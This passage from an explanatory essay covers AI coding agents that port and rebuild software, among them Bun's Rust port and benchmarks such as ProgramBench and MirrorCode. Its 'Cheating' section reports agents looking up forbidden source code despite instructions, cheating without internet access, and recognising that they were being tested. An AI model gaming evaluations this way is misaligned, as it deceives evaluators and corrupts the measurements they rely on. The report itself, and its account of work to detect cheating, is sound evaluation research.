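Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by searching the copy of Claude Code on his computer, where he found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust files. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

The database company Prisma tested both versions of Bun on a known memory leak. A test script used more than 900 mebibytes of memory after about 96 rounds on the Zig version, but stayed at or below about 118 mebibytes for 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. Prisma's pool of database connections also used to lock up after a paused machine restarted, and it recovered on the Rust version.

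Everyone else had to wait for a stable release. On 24 June, Sumner promised it for 7 July, but Piirainen lists repeated postponements through mid-August. By then the project had more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting, and a bot was making about 20 times as many commits as Sumner. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the release on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The port didn't take up all of that time, because the team also added many features and fixes, but the 11-day figure covers only the work up to passing the tests.

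The new version fixes over 2,900 issues found since Bun 1.3, and Claude Code's typical processor use fell by more than half. Bun's developers link the lower processor use mainly to changes in memory allocation and garbage collection, so it is poor evidence about the quality of the translation. But those changes show that the team could still modify the program deeply after agents had rewritten it.

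Later reports on the port are mostly positive. Trigger.dev, a company that runs background tasks for other developers, had kept Node.js alongside Bun on its servers. On 30 October, Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, announced a new option to run everything on Bun 1.4.4 alone.

A serious security flaw in Google's Brotli decoder, which unpacks compressed data, affected Bun that month. According to The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python and Other* (2026), Node.js and several Python packages had the same flaw, so the port didn't cause it. Version 1.4.4 includes the repaired decoder.

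Upgrading can still break projects. In November, エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) described four failures after moving two small projects to 1.4.4. One came from a removed function and another from stricter rules for a configuration file. All four were easy to fix, and they look more like the result of deliberate changes than of translation errors.

In October, Bun added a second port, this one of Microsoft's TypeScript checker, which finds mistakes in TypeScript code. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the port passes all 51,210 of the checker's official tests. This time, Sumner says such tests aren't enough for a program this complex. The team therefore deliberately broke the settings of 72 open-source projects and compared every error message with Microsoft's. Using the original program as an oracle in this way can reveal differences that nobody thought to write a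 test for, which partly answers Kelley's objection.

### Porting compared with designing

Bun is a large, complex program whose parts depend on one another, and businesses rely on it. Agents wrote nearly all of the new code, so the port is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can write only trivial software.

But the port tested very little of the agents' ability to design, because the Zig version already settled what Bun should do and how its parts should fit together. If the agents were unsure what a function did with an empty file, they could look it up. Bun.WebView, a feature new in Bun 1.4 that lets a program control a web browser, had no older version to consult. Somebody had to decide which actions to offer, what to call them and what should happen when a page fails to load.

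The port left some decisions open. The lifetimes weren't written down anywhere, and dividing the program into crates meant rearranging interdependent code. A purely mechanical translator couldn't have worked out the lifetimes or divided the program, but both results could be checked because the port had to compile and behave as before.

Bun's tests also suited a port unusually well. They are written in TypeScript and test Bun from the outside, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. Tests written in Zig would have needed porting too, and an agent that misread a function could have misread its test in the same way.

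Sumner knew the program better than anyone. Gergely thinks a similar port would probably succeed elsewhere, given a motivated engineer who knows the code well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens. Many old programs have neither such an engineer nor such tests. The case therefore can't refute the claim that a human has to stay in charge, although Sumner supervised the process far more than the code.

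His knowledge remains useful because the port changed so little. He says that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust, and the team finds the two very similar to work with. In Naur's terms, the programmers kept their theory of the program. If the agents had redesigned the program, the programmers would have had to build a new theory.

The port also fits Brooks's argument. If Sumner's estimate is right, it took 11 days of one engineer's time instead of about three years, a roughly hundredfold saving. Under Brooks's formula, this is possible only if at least 99% of the work was accidental in his sense. That is plausible for a port, since people had already done nearly all the essential work, but it would be a mistake to expect the same saving on a new program.

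The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks this kind of reply understates the achievement. He thinks AI can produce highly sophisticated software whenever people can build a system to verify it and direct the AI properly. The port is evidence for this when the verification system already exists. For most new software, building one means deciding what the program should do in thousands of situations, which is much of the work of design.

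Agents that could run the old program but not read its code would have to design the new program's structure themselves, though they could still find out what the old one did in any situation by trying it.

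## Tests in which agents rebuild an existing program without its source code

Two benchmarks from 2026 give an agent a working program and its manual but not its source code. The agent can run the program any number of times and has to write its own version that behaves the same way. It decides how to build that version and gets no help during the work. Hidden tests then check how closely the two programs match.

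### ProgramBench

For *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) collected 200 open-source command-line programs. These range from small tools to the video software FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the interpreter for the language PHP. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, the smallest 212 and the largest 2.7 million.

The agent can run the compiled program but can't read the file that contains it, so it can't turn the machine code back into source code. It has no internet access. It can write in any programming language and must submit its source code with a script that builds the program.

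Another agent, which could see the original source code, wrote the hidden tests. It kept adding tests to reach lines that no earlier test had executed. Each test runs the program with a certain input and checks what it prints, which files it creates or whether it reports an error. Some of the first tests were too weak. For example, a test that only checks for a normal exit will pass any program that doesn't crash. The team had such tests rewritten and deleted any that a dummy program could pass. The finished suites have a median of 770 tests per program. In a sample of 100 programs, they executed 79.7% of the original code on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests.

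In May 2026, none of the nine models passed every test on any of the 200 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with six programs (3%) "almost resolved", the benchmark's term for passing at least 95% of the tests. All the models did better on small tools, such as the search tool fzf, than on FFmpeg or PHP.

Each run was limited to six hours and 1,000 steps, but the agents submitted their work before reaching the limit in 98.1% of runs, and many did very little. The agent using GPT-5.4 called the model an average of 16 times per program, at a cost of 33 cents. It usually wrote nearly all its code in a single edit, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed an existing file, so it had little chance of finding its own mistakes.

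John Yang, who led the project, says in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) that the benchmark also tests curiosity. FFmpeg handles many audio and video formats, and an agent that never tries one of them can't learn how FFmpeg treats it, however well the agent programs. Fang-Pen Lin's information argument applies here in an unusual form, because the missing details are all available but the agent has to think to look for them.

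### Few files and long functions

Yang and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the originals. They used only the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests, so that the programs they compared did roughly the same job.

| | Original programs | Agents' versions |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Median number of files | 15 | 3 |
| Median depth of folders | 2 | 1 |

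The agents often put all their code in one file or a handful of files. The four models that the team examined more closely wrote programs with 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals, and the functions were 8% to 62% longer.

Some of the difference in length has causes other than code quality. A version that fails a fifth of the tests probably lacks some features. The agents also chose Python for 36% of runs, and Python usually needs fewer lines than C or Rust, the languages of many of the originals. The tests run the program without examining its code, so a single long file scores as well as a carefully divided program.

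These results therefore show what the agents do when nothing rewards good structure. Agents do not always write too little code, since Cursor's browser had far more than it needed. But a program that behaves correctly can still be hard to change. Yang says that even if a model reached 80% on ProgramBench by writing everything in single Python files, "we can ask more out of the models".

### The arithmetic of passing every test

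Full resolution is a harsh measure, especially when a program has hundreds of tests. If an agent passes each of *n* tests with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of passing them all is *p*^*n*, as with the accumulating errors discussed earlier.

| Number of tests | Chance of passing all at 99% each | Chance of passing all at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 68% | 96% |
| 770 | 0.04% | 46% |

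An agent that gets 99% of behaviours right would fail, on average, about eight of the 770 tests for a typical ProgramBench program. It would almost never pass them all, so its score for fully resolved programs would be close to zero. Its score for almost resolved programs would be close to 100%, because a program with 770 tests counts as almost resolved with up to 38 failures.

Real failures aren't independent, because one mistake can break many tests. If an agent misunderstands how a program prints dates, every test that prints a date will fail. SuanNi's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* traces 19 tests that Opus 4.7 failed to two bugs. Suppose the 770 tests cover 38 features, with about 20 tests for each, and a mistake in a feature makes all of its tests fail. If the agent gets each feature right 99% of the time, each test still passes 99% of the time, but the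 chance of passing all of them is 68%, compared with 0.04% if failures were independent.

The number of failed tests is also a poor measure of how serious the faults are. One misspelled message may cause twenty failures, while a bug that makes a database lose data may cause only one.

Another drawback of all-or-nothing scoring is that one unfair test can make a whole program unsolvable. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 programs and reported that no test used a command missing from the documentation. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an essay about the benchmark, disputes this. It says that the tests for seqtk, a program for handling biological sequences, use two commands that the agent cannot find in the material it receives. If so, an agent could resolve seqtk only by guessing the commands' names or remembering them from training.

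A commenter on the essay noticed that the original program fails 79 of the tests written for one task, about a tenth of the total. These failures matter less because ProgramBench doesn't count any test that the original can't pass reliably. Another commenter asked how well people would do. Nobody has measured that, and Yang says he couldn't write FFmpeg from scratch in a month. A score of zero on FFmpeg therefore doesn't show that models are worse than people at rebuilding it.

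The essay suggests giving important features more weight, or checking whether other software still works with the rebuilt program. Carlini did something similar when he had Claude's compiler build Linux. One commenter proposes a stricter test, in which a second model reads both programs and looks for an input that makes them behave differently. The agent would succeed only when the second model could no longer find such an input.

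### MirrorCode

In April 2026, a month before ProgramBench appeared, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The evidence came from an early version of another benchmark, which METR developed with the research group Epoch AI. The full version came out in June.

The 25 programs described on Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. As in ProgramBench, the agent gets the documentation and can run the original program, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. It also gets some of the tests and a tool for running its program against them at any time. On average, Epoch AI keeps 34% of a program's tests hidden. To solve a task, the new program must print exactly what the original prints in every test, including the hidden ones.

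In the best-known result, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks.

The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a seldom-used command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls them near-perfect but doesn't count the task as solved, because its strict rule requires a program to pass every test. An agent with an independent 2,000-in-2,001 chance of passing each test would pass them all only about 37% of the time.

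The estimate of human time is much less reliable than the test results. Before the release, Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main developer, said on an Epoch AI podcast that such estimates were guesses with no data behind them. METR has better evidence of human time for its usual tasks, because it pays people to do most of them.

Another run, an attempt at one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human help. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that none of the models solved any of the large programs at the benchmark's launch, so this attempt must have failed too. It shows how long an agent can keep working, but not that it can finish a program of that size. Failed attempts across the benchmark typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

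Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%. All the models could reliably rebuild the small programs, which raises these averages. Epoch AI thinks the best models of a year earlier would have reached about 30%.

A reader of the newsletter objected in a comment that most of the programs are collections of ordinary functions, which an agent can write one at a time with little sense of architecture. The objection partly applies to gotree. Its 40 commands presumably share code for reading and writing data, but an agent could add many of them separately. By the measure of length used earlier, such a program is a shorter task than its line count suggests.

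The objection is weaker for other programs. Before the release, Adamczewski named CommonMark as the hardest task that an agent could definitely do. CommonMark converts Markdown, a simple formatting language, to HTML, and the original has about 16,000 lines of C. A list in Markdown can contain a quotation that contains another list, so an agent can't get each formatting rule right in isolation.

### Why the results seemed to disagree

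Within a few weeks, readers heard both that agents could do weeks of programming on their own and that they couldn't rebuild a single program. Several differences between the benchmarks help explain these conflicting claims.

| | ProgramBench, May 2026 | MirrorCode, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200, up to 2.7 million lines | 25, from small utilities to about 100,000 lines |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two thirds |
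| Limits | Six hours and 1,000 steps | A billion tokens for small and medium programs, more for large ones; no time limit |
| Programming language | The agent's choice | Set by the benchmark |
| Needed for full resolution | Every test | Every test |
| Best full-resolution rate | 0% | 56% |

Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per ProgramBench task, while its gotree run cost about 66 times as much and would have exceeded ProgramBench's time limit. But raising that limit alone would probably have made little difference in ProgramBench, because the agents nearly always stopped before reaching it.

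The visible tests may explain why agents kept going in MirrorCode. If an agent runs 1,300 tests and 40 fail, the failures show that the work isn't finished and where to look next. Adamczewski similarly says that agents given precise specifications can work through many times the length of their context window because they can measure their progress. In ProgramBench, by contrast, an agent has to devise its own comparisons with the original program and decide when it has made enough of them.

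The tests also differ in what they cover. ProgramBench's test writer tried to reach every line of the original source, including code for rare situations. MirrorCode's tests come partly from the original developers' tests and real data, and the agent can get a good idea of what the hidden tests check from the visible examples.

The two benchmarks differ less in how they score programs than in how their results were reported. Both require a program to pass every test to count as fully resolved, so the gotree run falls short by one test under either rule. Epoch AI presented that run as a near-perfect success, while the first reports about ProgramBench led with the score of zero for full resolution.

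Nobody has published results for the same programs under both sets of conditions, so how much each difference contributed is unknown. An informative experiment would be to give ProgramBench's agents two thirds of the tests and change nothing else.

### Scores since the launches

In ProgramBench's first results, no model fully resolved any task. About a week later, GPT-5.5 fully resolved cmatrix, a small program that fills the screen with falling characters. It wrote its version in Python, although the original is in another language. SuanNi reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded only at its two highest effort settings.

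Since then, agents have improved far more at making close copies than at making perfect ones. An October 2026 copy of ProgramBench's results table lists Claude Opus 5.5 with 70.5% of programs almost resolved, or 141 programs, compared with six for Opus 4.7 in May. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 fully resolved only 7%, or 14 programs, which placed it third among 66 models. The two figures belong to different models, but you would expect a large gap given the arithmetic above.

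Anthropic's safeguards pass certain requests made to the Fable models on to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports in a chart that this happened 100% of the time for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, so the score recorded for Fable 5 may be the weaker model's. If the same happened with Fable 5.1, its 7% score is too low.

In May, Yang guessed that in a year to a year and a half, a model would fully resolve 80% of the programs. He thought models would resolve tools with a narrow purpose first, and that FFmpeg was "a different league". An agent that is already close to fully resolving 141 programs may need to fix only a few bugs in many of them, so the share it fully resolves could rise quickly. But the last bugs may be the hardest for agents to notice without seeing the tests.

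MirrorCode's current leaderboard is stricter than the version that produced the 56%. It leaves out the small programs, and the agent must rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and Ada, which has much less public code to learn from. The agent gets three attempts at each task, each limited to ten billion tokens and seven days, so the 19-day run wouldn't fit. Because of these changes, Epoch AI warns against comparing the new scores with the old ones. It still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

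### Cheating

An agent with internet access could look up the program's source code. To test how often this happens, Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted access and told them not to cheat. Nine LLM judges then read the record of each run, and the team flagged a run if most judges saw a violation.

The share of flagged tasks was 1% for GPT-5 mini, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In most of the flagged runs, the agent had looked up the source code. But for the three models that were flagged most, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks. Yang describes a case that split them five to four. The agent had found the code on the website SourceForge, and four judges thought this was acceptable because the instructions had named only GitHub. The team decided that it couldn't police such cases reliably, so it blocked internet access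 in the main tests.

Snorkel AI (2026) notes that ProgramBench's team later described agents cheating even without internet access. In 49% of trials on Snorkel AI's own benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, Fable 5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 2% for GPT-5.5. Agents that showed such signs tended to look for an existing solution.

MirrorCode is meant to make cheating useless rather than forbid it. Epoch AI tests the agent's code on a separate system that doesn't have the original program, so code that secretly runs the original would fail. The hidden tests catch an agent that only stores the expected outputs. As a final check, Epoch AI told agents to get a high score by any trick they could find, and none succeeded. These precautions make it much less likely that agents succeeded on MirrorCode by cheating during the run.

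### Memorised source code

These tests don't stop an agent from using code it saw in training. The programs in ProgramBench and MirrorCode are all open source, and popular ones exist in many copies. An agent that remembers how gotree works needs less skill to rebuild it.

Press (2026), one of ProgramBench's creators, argues that models can't have memorised the answers, because their first scores were close to zero. This is a good argument against the idea that models can recite whole programs, but a much weaker one against partial memory. Under the benchmark's scoring rule, a program that fails any test gets no credit, so a model that remembered 95% of a program's logic could still score zero.

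In another check, Yang and colleagues required the agent to use a different programming language from the original. If the models were copying code from memory, their scores should fall. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but improved by 4.2% for all three GPT models and hardly changed for the others. The Opus results could reflect some help from memory, but they could also reflect agents having to give up the language that best suited the job. The GPT models may have gained because the rule pushed agents towards Python, which they used in 51% of these runs.

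A new language is a limited safeguard. Lattner thought Claude had in effect translated parts of existing compilers into Rust, and the port of Bun shows how well agents translate code they can see. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) point out that two pieces of code can do the same thing without looking alike, so a check for copied text can miss a method the model has memorized. To study this, they compared two versions of one model, only one of which had been trained on the code in question.

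Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that the models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorisation therefore can't explain the results by itself, though Epoch AI accepts that it may have helped. Epoch AI also keeps three of the 25 programs private, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on those tasks.

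A program whose source code had never been public would be a better test. Many companies have old internal tools with a manual and code that can't be read outside the company, so they could run this experiment themselves. Epoch AI expects its results to hold for such programs.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon combines results from many tasks into one figure. METR measures a task's length by the time a person would need to do it, and fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours should succeed at about half of 16-hour tasks. It may finish them much faster than a person would, and it will sometimes succeed at longer ones.

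METR found in 2025 that models' time horizons had been growing exponentially from one generation to the next. By May 2026 the best models had reached 16 hours, the longest time horizon METR could measure reliably, so their real time horizons may have been longer.

Gotree seems to be far beyond this. At 40 hours a week, Epoch AI's estimate of two to 17 weeks comes to between 80 and 680 hours. But one success doesn't establish a time horizon of several weeks, as a rough calculation shows. METR's curve has approximately the form

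success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls. If tasks have to be five times shorter for 80% success, the middle of the range in METR's original study, *b* is about 0.86. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours would then succeed at 20% of 80-hour tasks and about 4% of 680-hour tasks. With 25 programs to try, a few successes of that length wouldn't be surprising.

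Gotree was also an easier kind of task than its length suggests, because the agent could check most of the required behaviour at any time. Engineers writing a new program can rarely do this.

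## Tests in which agents build software from a written specification

In several other benchmarks, the agent starts with an empty folder and a document that describes what the software must do, and it has no running program to consult. An agent in ProgramBench can run the program to see how it treats an empty file, for example, but an agent in these benchmarks has to find the answer in the document or work it out. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares the two kinds of task and notes that, without a running program, the agent can check its work only against the specification.

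An agent that works from a written specification doesn't have to discover the requirements by experiment. But its work is harder to check, because it has no oracle to supply the correct output and must write its own tests from a document it may have misread.

### E2E-SWE

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 186 tasks of this kind. The researchers work at Meta, which developed one of the models. Each task comes from a real open-source project, and the median project has about 7,400 lines of code in 46 files. The tasks cover 11 programming languages, but more than half are in Python. They include parsers, databases, network tools and simulations.

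A typical specification is about 17,000 characters, or roughly six pages. It describes what users of the software can do and leaves the internal design to the agent. The agent has up to four hours and no internet access. Afterwards, the harness copies the agent's code into a fresh environment, runs the agent's installation script and then the hidden tests. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

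| Model | Tasks fully resolved (average of four runs) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% |

Opus 4.6 wrote the C compiler in early 2026. Opus 5, released later that year, resolved three times as many tasks. Tests of Opus 4.6 alone would have supported the conclusion that agents fail at most projects of this size, but that conclusion would have been out of date within months.

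Opus 5 also reasoned far more than Opus 4.6, using about 180,000 reasoning tokens per task compared with 37,500. Its longest stretch of reasoning usually came around the fourth step, and Ding and colleagues think the agent was planning the whole project in these early stretches. Opus 4.6 never reasoned for long at once, and its longest stretch usually came around the 68th step. Early planning may have helped, but GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 61.2% of the tasks with only about 48,000 reasoning tokens, so a model doesn't need nearly as much reasoning as Opus 5 used.

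The programs in ProgramBench are of similar size, but Opus 4.6 fully resolved none of them. One reason is that a typical ProgramBench task has 770 hidden tests, compared with 38 for a typical E2E-SWE task, which gives an agent more chances to fail. Another is that the E2E-SWE agent is given a written specification of all the required behaviour. Memorised code seems to explain little of Opus 5's score. In 25 tasks, more than half of its code overlapped with the original, but excluding those tasks would lower its score by only about one percentage point.

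### Tests that reject correct programs

Unfair tests make a model's score too low. A test is unfair if it checks something the specification doesn't mention or accepts only one of several reasonable choices. For example, the specification might require an error message for a missing file, but the test expects a particular wording. A single unfair test can make a whole task unsolvable, as it can in ProgramBench.

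Ding and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing new tests for each task, because a project's own tests often call internal functions that a new version need not contain. LLM reviewers then compared the tests with the specification and examined how agents had failed, and another agent fixed the faults the reviewers found.

Afterwards, the team had Opus 5 judge every failure in 744 attempts by four models. It attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 attempts (3.9%). In 13 of these, the agent had also made mistakes. The other 16 would have counted as successes without the unfair tests, raising the average score by 2.2 percentage points. The judge was one of the models under test and could have erred in either direction. But even if it missed two wrongly failed attempts for each one it found, the average would rise by less than seven points.

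SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark in which agents fix bugs in existing programs, had much bigger problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop relying on it. According to Ding and colleagues, OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's tasks and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose these tasks because models kept failing them, so they are not a representative sample of the benchmark.

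OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Ding and colleagues cite another audit, of 789 attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, which found that the tests had rejected reasonable solutions in 24.0% of cases. OpenAI later audited the benchmark too, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI found roughly 30% of the tasks flawed and withdrew its recommendation.

Unfair tests may also explain some very low scores on building from a specification. Ding and colleagues ran their 13 models on NL2Repo-Bench, an older benchmark of 104 Python projects that grades agents with each project's own tests. The projects are smaller than those in E2E-SWE, but Opus 5 resolved only 22.1% of them, Fable 5 resolved 19.2%, and every other model resolved between 7.7% and 14.4%. Ding and colleagues suspect that many of the tasks are impossible. That is plausible, but low scores alone can't confirm it,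 because longer test suites would also lower scores.

### From a requirement to a hidden test

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller set of 17 tasks. One task is to build a TOML parser, and a single requirement from it shows how detailed these specifications are.

When a TOML file contains a number such as 0.1, Python normally stores it as a binary fraction, which can only approximate 0.1. The difference rarely matters for the width of a window, but it can matter for a price. The specification therefore requires the parser to let programmers supply a converter, such as Python's `Decimal`, which stores decimal numbers exactly. The parser must not pass whole numbers to the converter. If the converter returns a list or a dictionary, the parser must report a different kind of error from the one it reports for invalid TOML.

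A second document, the interface contract, specifies the names the agent's code must use. It requires a function called `loads` with an option called `parse_float`. The hidden tests could not call the code without these names.

One test passes `Decimal` to the parser as its converter, gives it the text 0.1 and checks that the result is exactly 0.1. If an agent's parser turns the text into a binary fraction before passing it to the converter, the result is 0.1000000000000000055... and the test fails. The same parser would give the right results with the default converter, so an agent that tried only the default would not notice the mistake.

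Nobody could infer the rule about lists and dictionaries from the request "write a TOML parser". LLMs wrote the specification by studying the code, documentation and tests of an existing parser called tomli. This matches Fang-Pen Lin's information argument, because the details had to come from a source other than the request. With all the details written down, 14 of the 18 combinations of model and harness passed all 302 tests.

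### Near misses and unfinished runs

Each combination had one run of up to two hours on each task. GPT-6 Astra in Codex did best, solving 15 of the 17 tasks. On the other two, it failed 2 of 507 tests for software that reads and writes YAML, another configuration format, and 12 of 320 tests for a navigation filter, which estimates position from sensor readings. No combination solved the navigation filter task. With so few tasks, these results are imprecise. If the 17 tasks were a random sample, 15 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 64% to 99%.

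Of the 306 runs, 134 succeeded and 172 failed. In 121 of the failures, the agent submitted a program that failed some tests. Of those 121 programs, 95 passed at least 90% of their tests, including 23 that passed at least 99%.

The other 51 runs never got a complete result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting anything. None of the seven best combinations had such a run. A weak model's score on this benchmark may therefore reflect trouble finishing a long job as well as trouble programming. The strongest models mostly failed because they got a few details wrong.

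Yang, Shi and colleagues deliberately took the first 11 tasks from well-known projects that models had probably seen in training. The agents succeeded in 51% of runs on those tasks and 31% of runs on the other six. The models' memory of those projects may explain part of the difference, but the other six tasks may also be harder.

### How much the harness matters

Four of the models ran in two harnesses each, one from the model's developer and one called OpenCode.

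| Model | Solved in the developer's own harness | Solved in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 | 9 |

The same model solved up to three more tasks in one harness than in the other, and Opus 5.5 did better outside its developer's harness. But Yang, Shi and colleagues warn that some of these differences may be luck, since each figure comes from one run per task. GPT-6 Astra solved four tasks only in Codex and one only in OpenCode. If the two harnesses were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 37.5% of the time. On the four tasks solved only in Codex, the OpenCode runs failed about 15 of 1,559 tests. A few small mistakes can therefore produce most of a three-task difference.

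*RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it used many more tasks. The agent gets four example tests and a description of some functions in a library, and has to reproduce those functions in another programming language. Each task covers only the functions that one short program uses. On 400 Python-to-JavaScript tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded 26% of the time in one harness and 44% in another, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

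Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model tested, scored 51% and 55% in the same two harnesses. Stronger models may depend less on the harness, but one comparison isn't enough to establish this.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how each harness manages the context window. In the worse harness, agents sometimes failed even the four tests in their instructions, as if they had lost track of them. This is one of the faults Conrad Irwin described, and here changing the harness but not the model reduced it.

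A second agent that wrote tests also helped. After up to two rounds of testing and repair, DeepSeek's score in the worse harness rose from 26% to 43%. But the testing agent could run the original library to find the right answers, which an agent with only a specification cannot do.

### Why scores fall on large projects

The projects above mostly have a few thousand lines. *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models could rebuild 522 Python packages of very different sizes. A score of 0 means the rebuilt package passed no more tests than an empty package, and a score of 1 means it passed as many as the original. The average score fell from 0.393 for the smallest packages, with about six modules (files of code) each, to 0.038 for the largest, with about 119.

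The study differs from the other two benchmarks in several ways, so its results aren't enough to conclude that agents can't build large programs from a description.

| | E2E-SWE | Zero2Repo | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets | A specification in prose | Requirements and an interface contract | The package's interface and its own tests |
| Tests used for grading | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
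| Limit on work | Four hours | Two hours | Five attempts per module |
| Credit for partial success | No | No | Yes |
| Fully resolved by Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | Not tested | 5.9% |

Opus 5 had the best score on E2E-SWE but came fourth here, behind GPT-5.4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. This suggests that the test conditions affected the results considerably. Jin and colleagues ran all the models at their default level of reasoning, whereas Ding and colleagues used the highest level that ran reliably. Jin and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, any Fable model or any GPT-6 model, and several older open models lowered the average. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, but its score fell from 0.525 on the smallest packages to 0.129 on the largest.

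The runs were also short and cheap. The median run took about 18 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Terra's runs cost an average of $1.55. The model wrote about 48,000 tokens per package, and the packages have 44 modules on average, so it wrote about 1,100 tokens per module, including repeated attempts. That is enough for roughly 110 lines of code if the model did no reasoning and made no mistakes. In E2E-SWE, where projects have a similar number of files, the same model wrote about 117,000 tokens per project.

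The scoring also puts large packages at a disadvantage. A package that Python can't load scores zero, however good most of its modules are, and a larger package has more modules that can stop it from loading. Haystack, for example, has 298 modules and keeps an index in which its components must register. If the index is incomplete, Haystack won't load, and the agent passes none of the package's 5,876 tests.

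GPT-5.6 Terra scored zero on 214 packages. On 84 of them it never wrote some of the modules, and on 61 the package couldn't load or didn't match the required interface. Only 34 of the 214 ran but failed the tests after every attempt. Problems with the environment or other software the package needed caused the remaining 35 zeros.

Two results make it less likely that the budget or the harness explains these scores. Allowing eight attempts per module instead of five raised GPT-5.6 Terra's average score only from 0.318 to 0.344. Other harnesses, including Claude Code, produced similar scores and a similar decline with size. But even these runs cost less than $2.50 per package, about a hundredth of what the MirrorCode agent spent on gotree.

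Jin and colleagues also had a reason to want a difficult baseline, because their paper introduces a tool that gives agents reusable pieces of code. With the tool, GPT-5.6 Terra's score on the largest packages rose from 0.129 to 0.338. Some of those pieces came from the project the agent was rebuilding, and without them the score was 0.221. The model can therefore do better on large packages when it has less code to write.

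The study is good evidence that agents seldom rebuild large packages in short, cheap runs. Testing whether size itself limits the agents would require giving them hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens for each of the 82 largest packages.

### Whole web products

*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, August 2026) reports how well eight models built imitations of 12 web products, including the scheduling service Calendly and the online shop software Shopify. Half of each score came from automated tests and half from an agent that used the finished product in a browser. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging 74%. The researchers work for Mercor, which supplies AI developers with work by human experts for training and testing models, so the company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that such work might fix.

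Many of the faults would not have appeared in a quick demonstration. In 22 of 24 attempts to build the online shop, two customers could both buy the last item in stock. This can happen if the program checks the stock for both orders before it records either sale. The usual remedy is to make each check and sale a single step that another order can't interrupt. As with the lock-free queue described earlier, such code may work until two events happen in a particular sequence.

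The agents also made mistakes with rules that depend on dates and times. In 18 of 24 attempts at the scheduling service, customers could book appointments in the hour skipped when the clocks go forward. In 17 of 24 attempts at a system for employees' leave, the program got the rate wrong at the point where longer service earns more leave, and the error carried over into later balances. The leave system resembles the payroll system suggested earlier as a harder test. The agents had a specification, so their difficulty was in applying the rules correctly.

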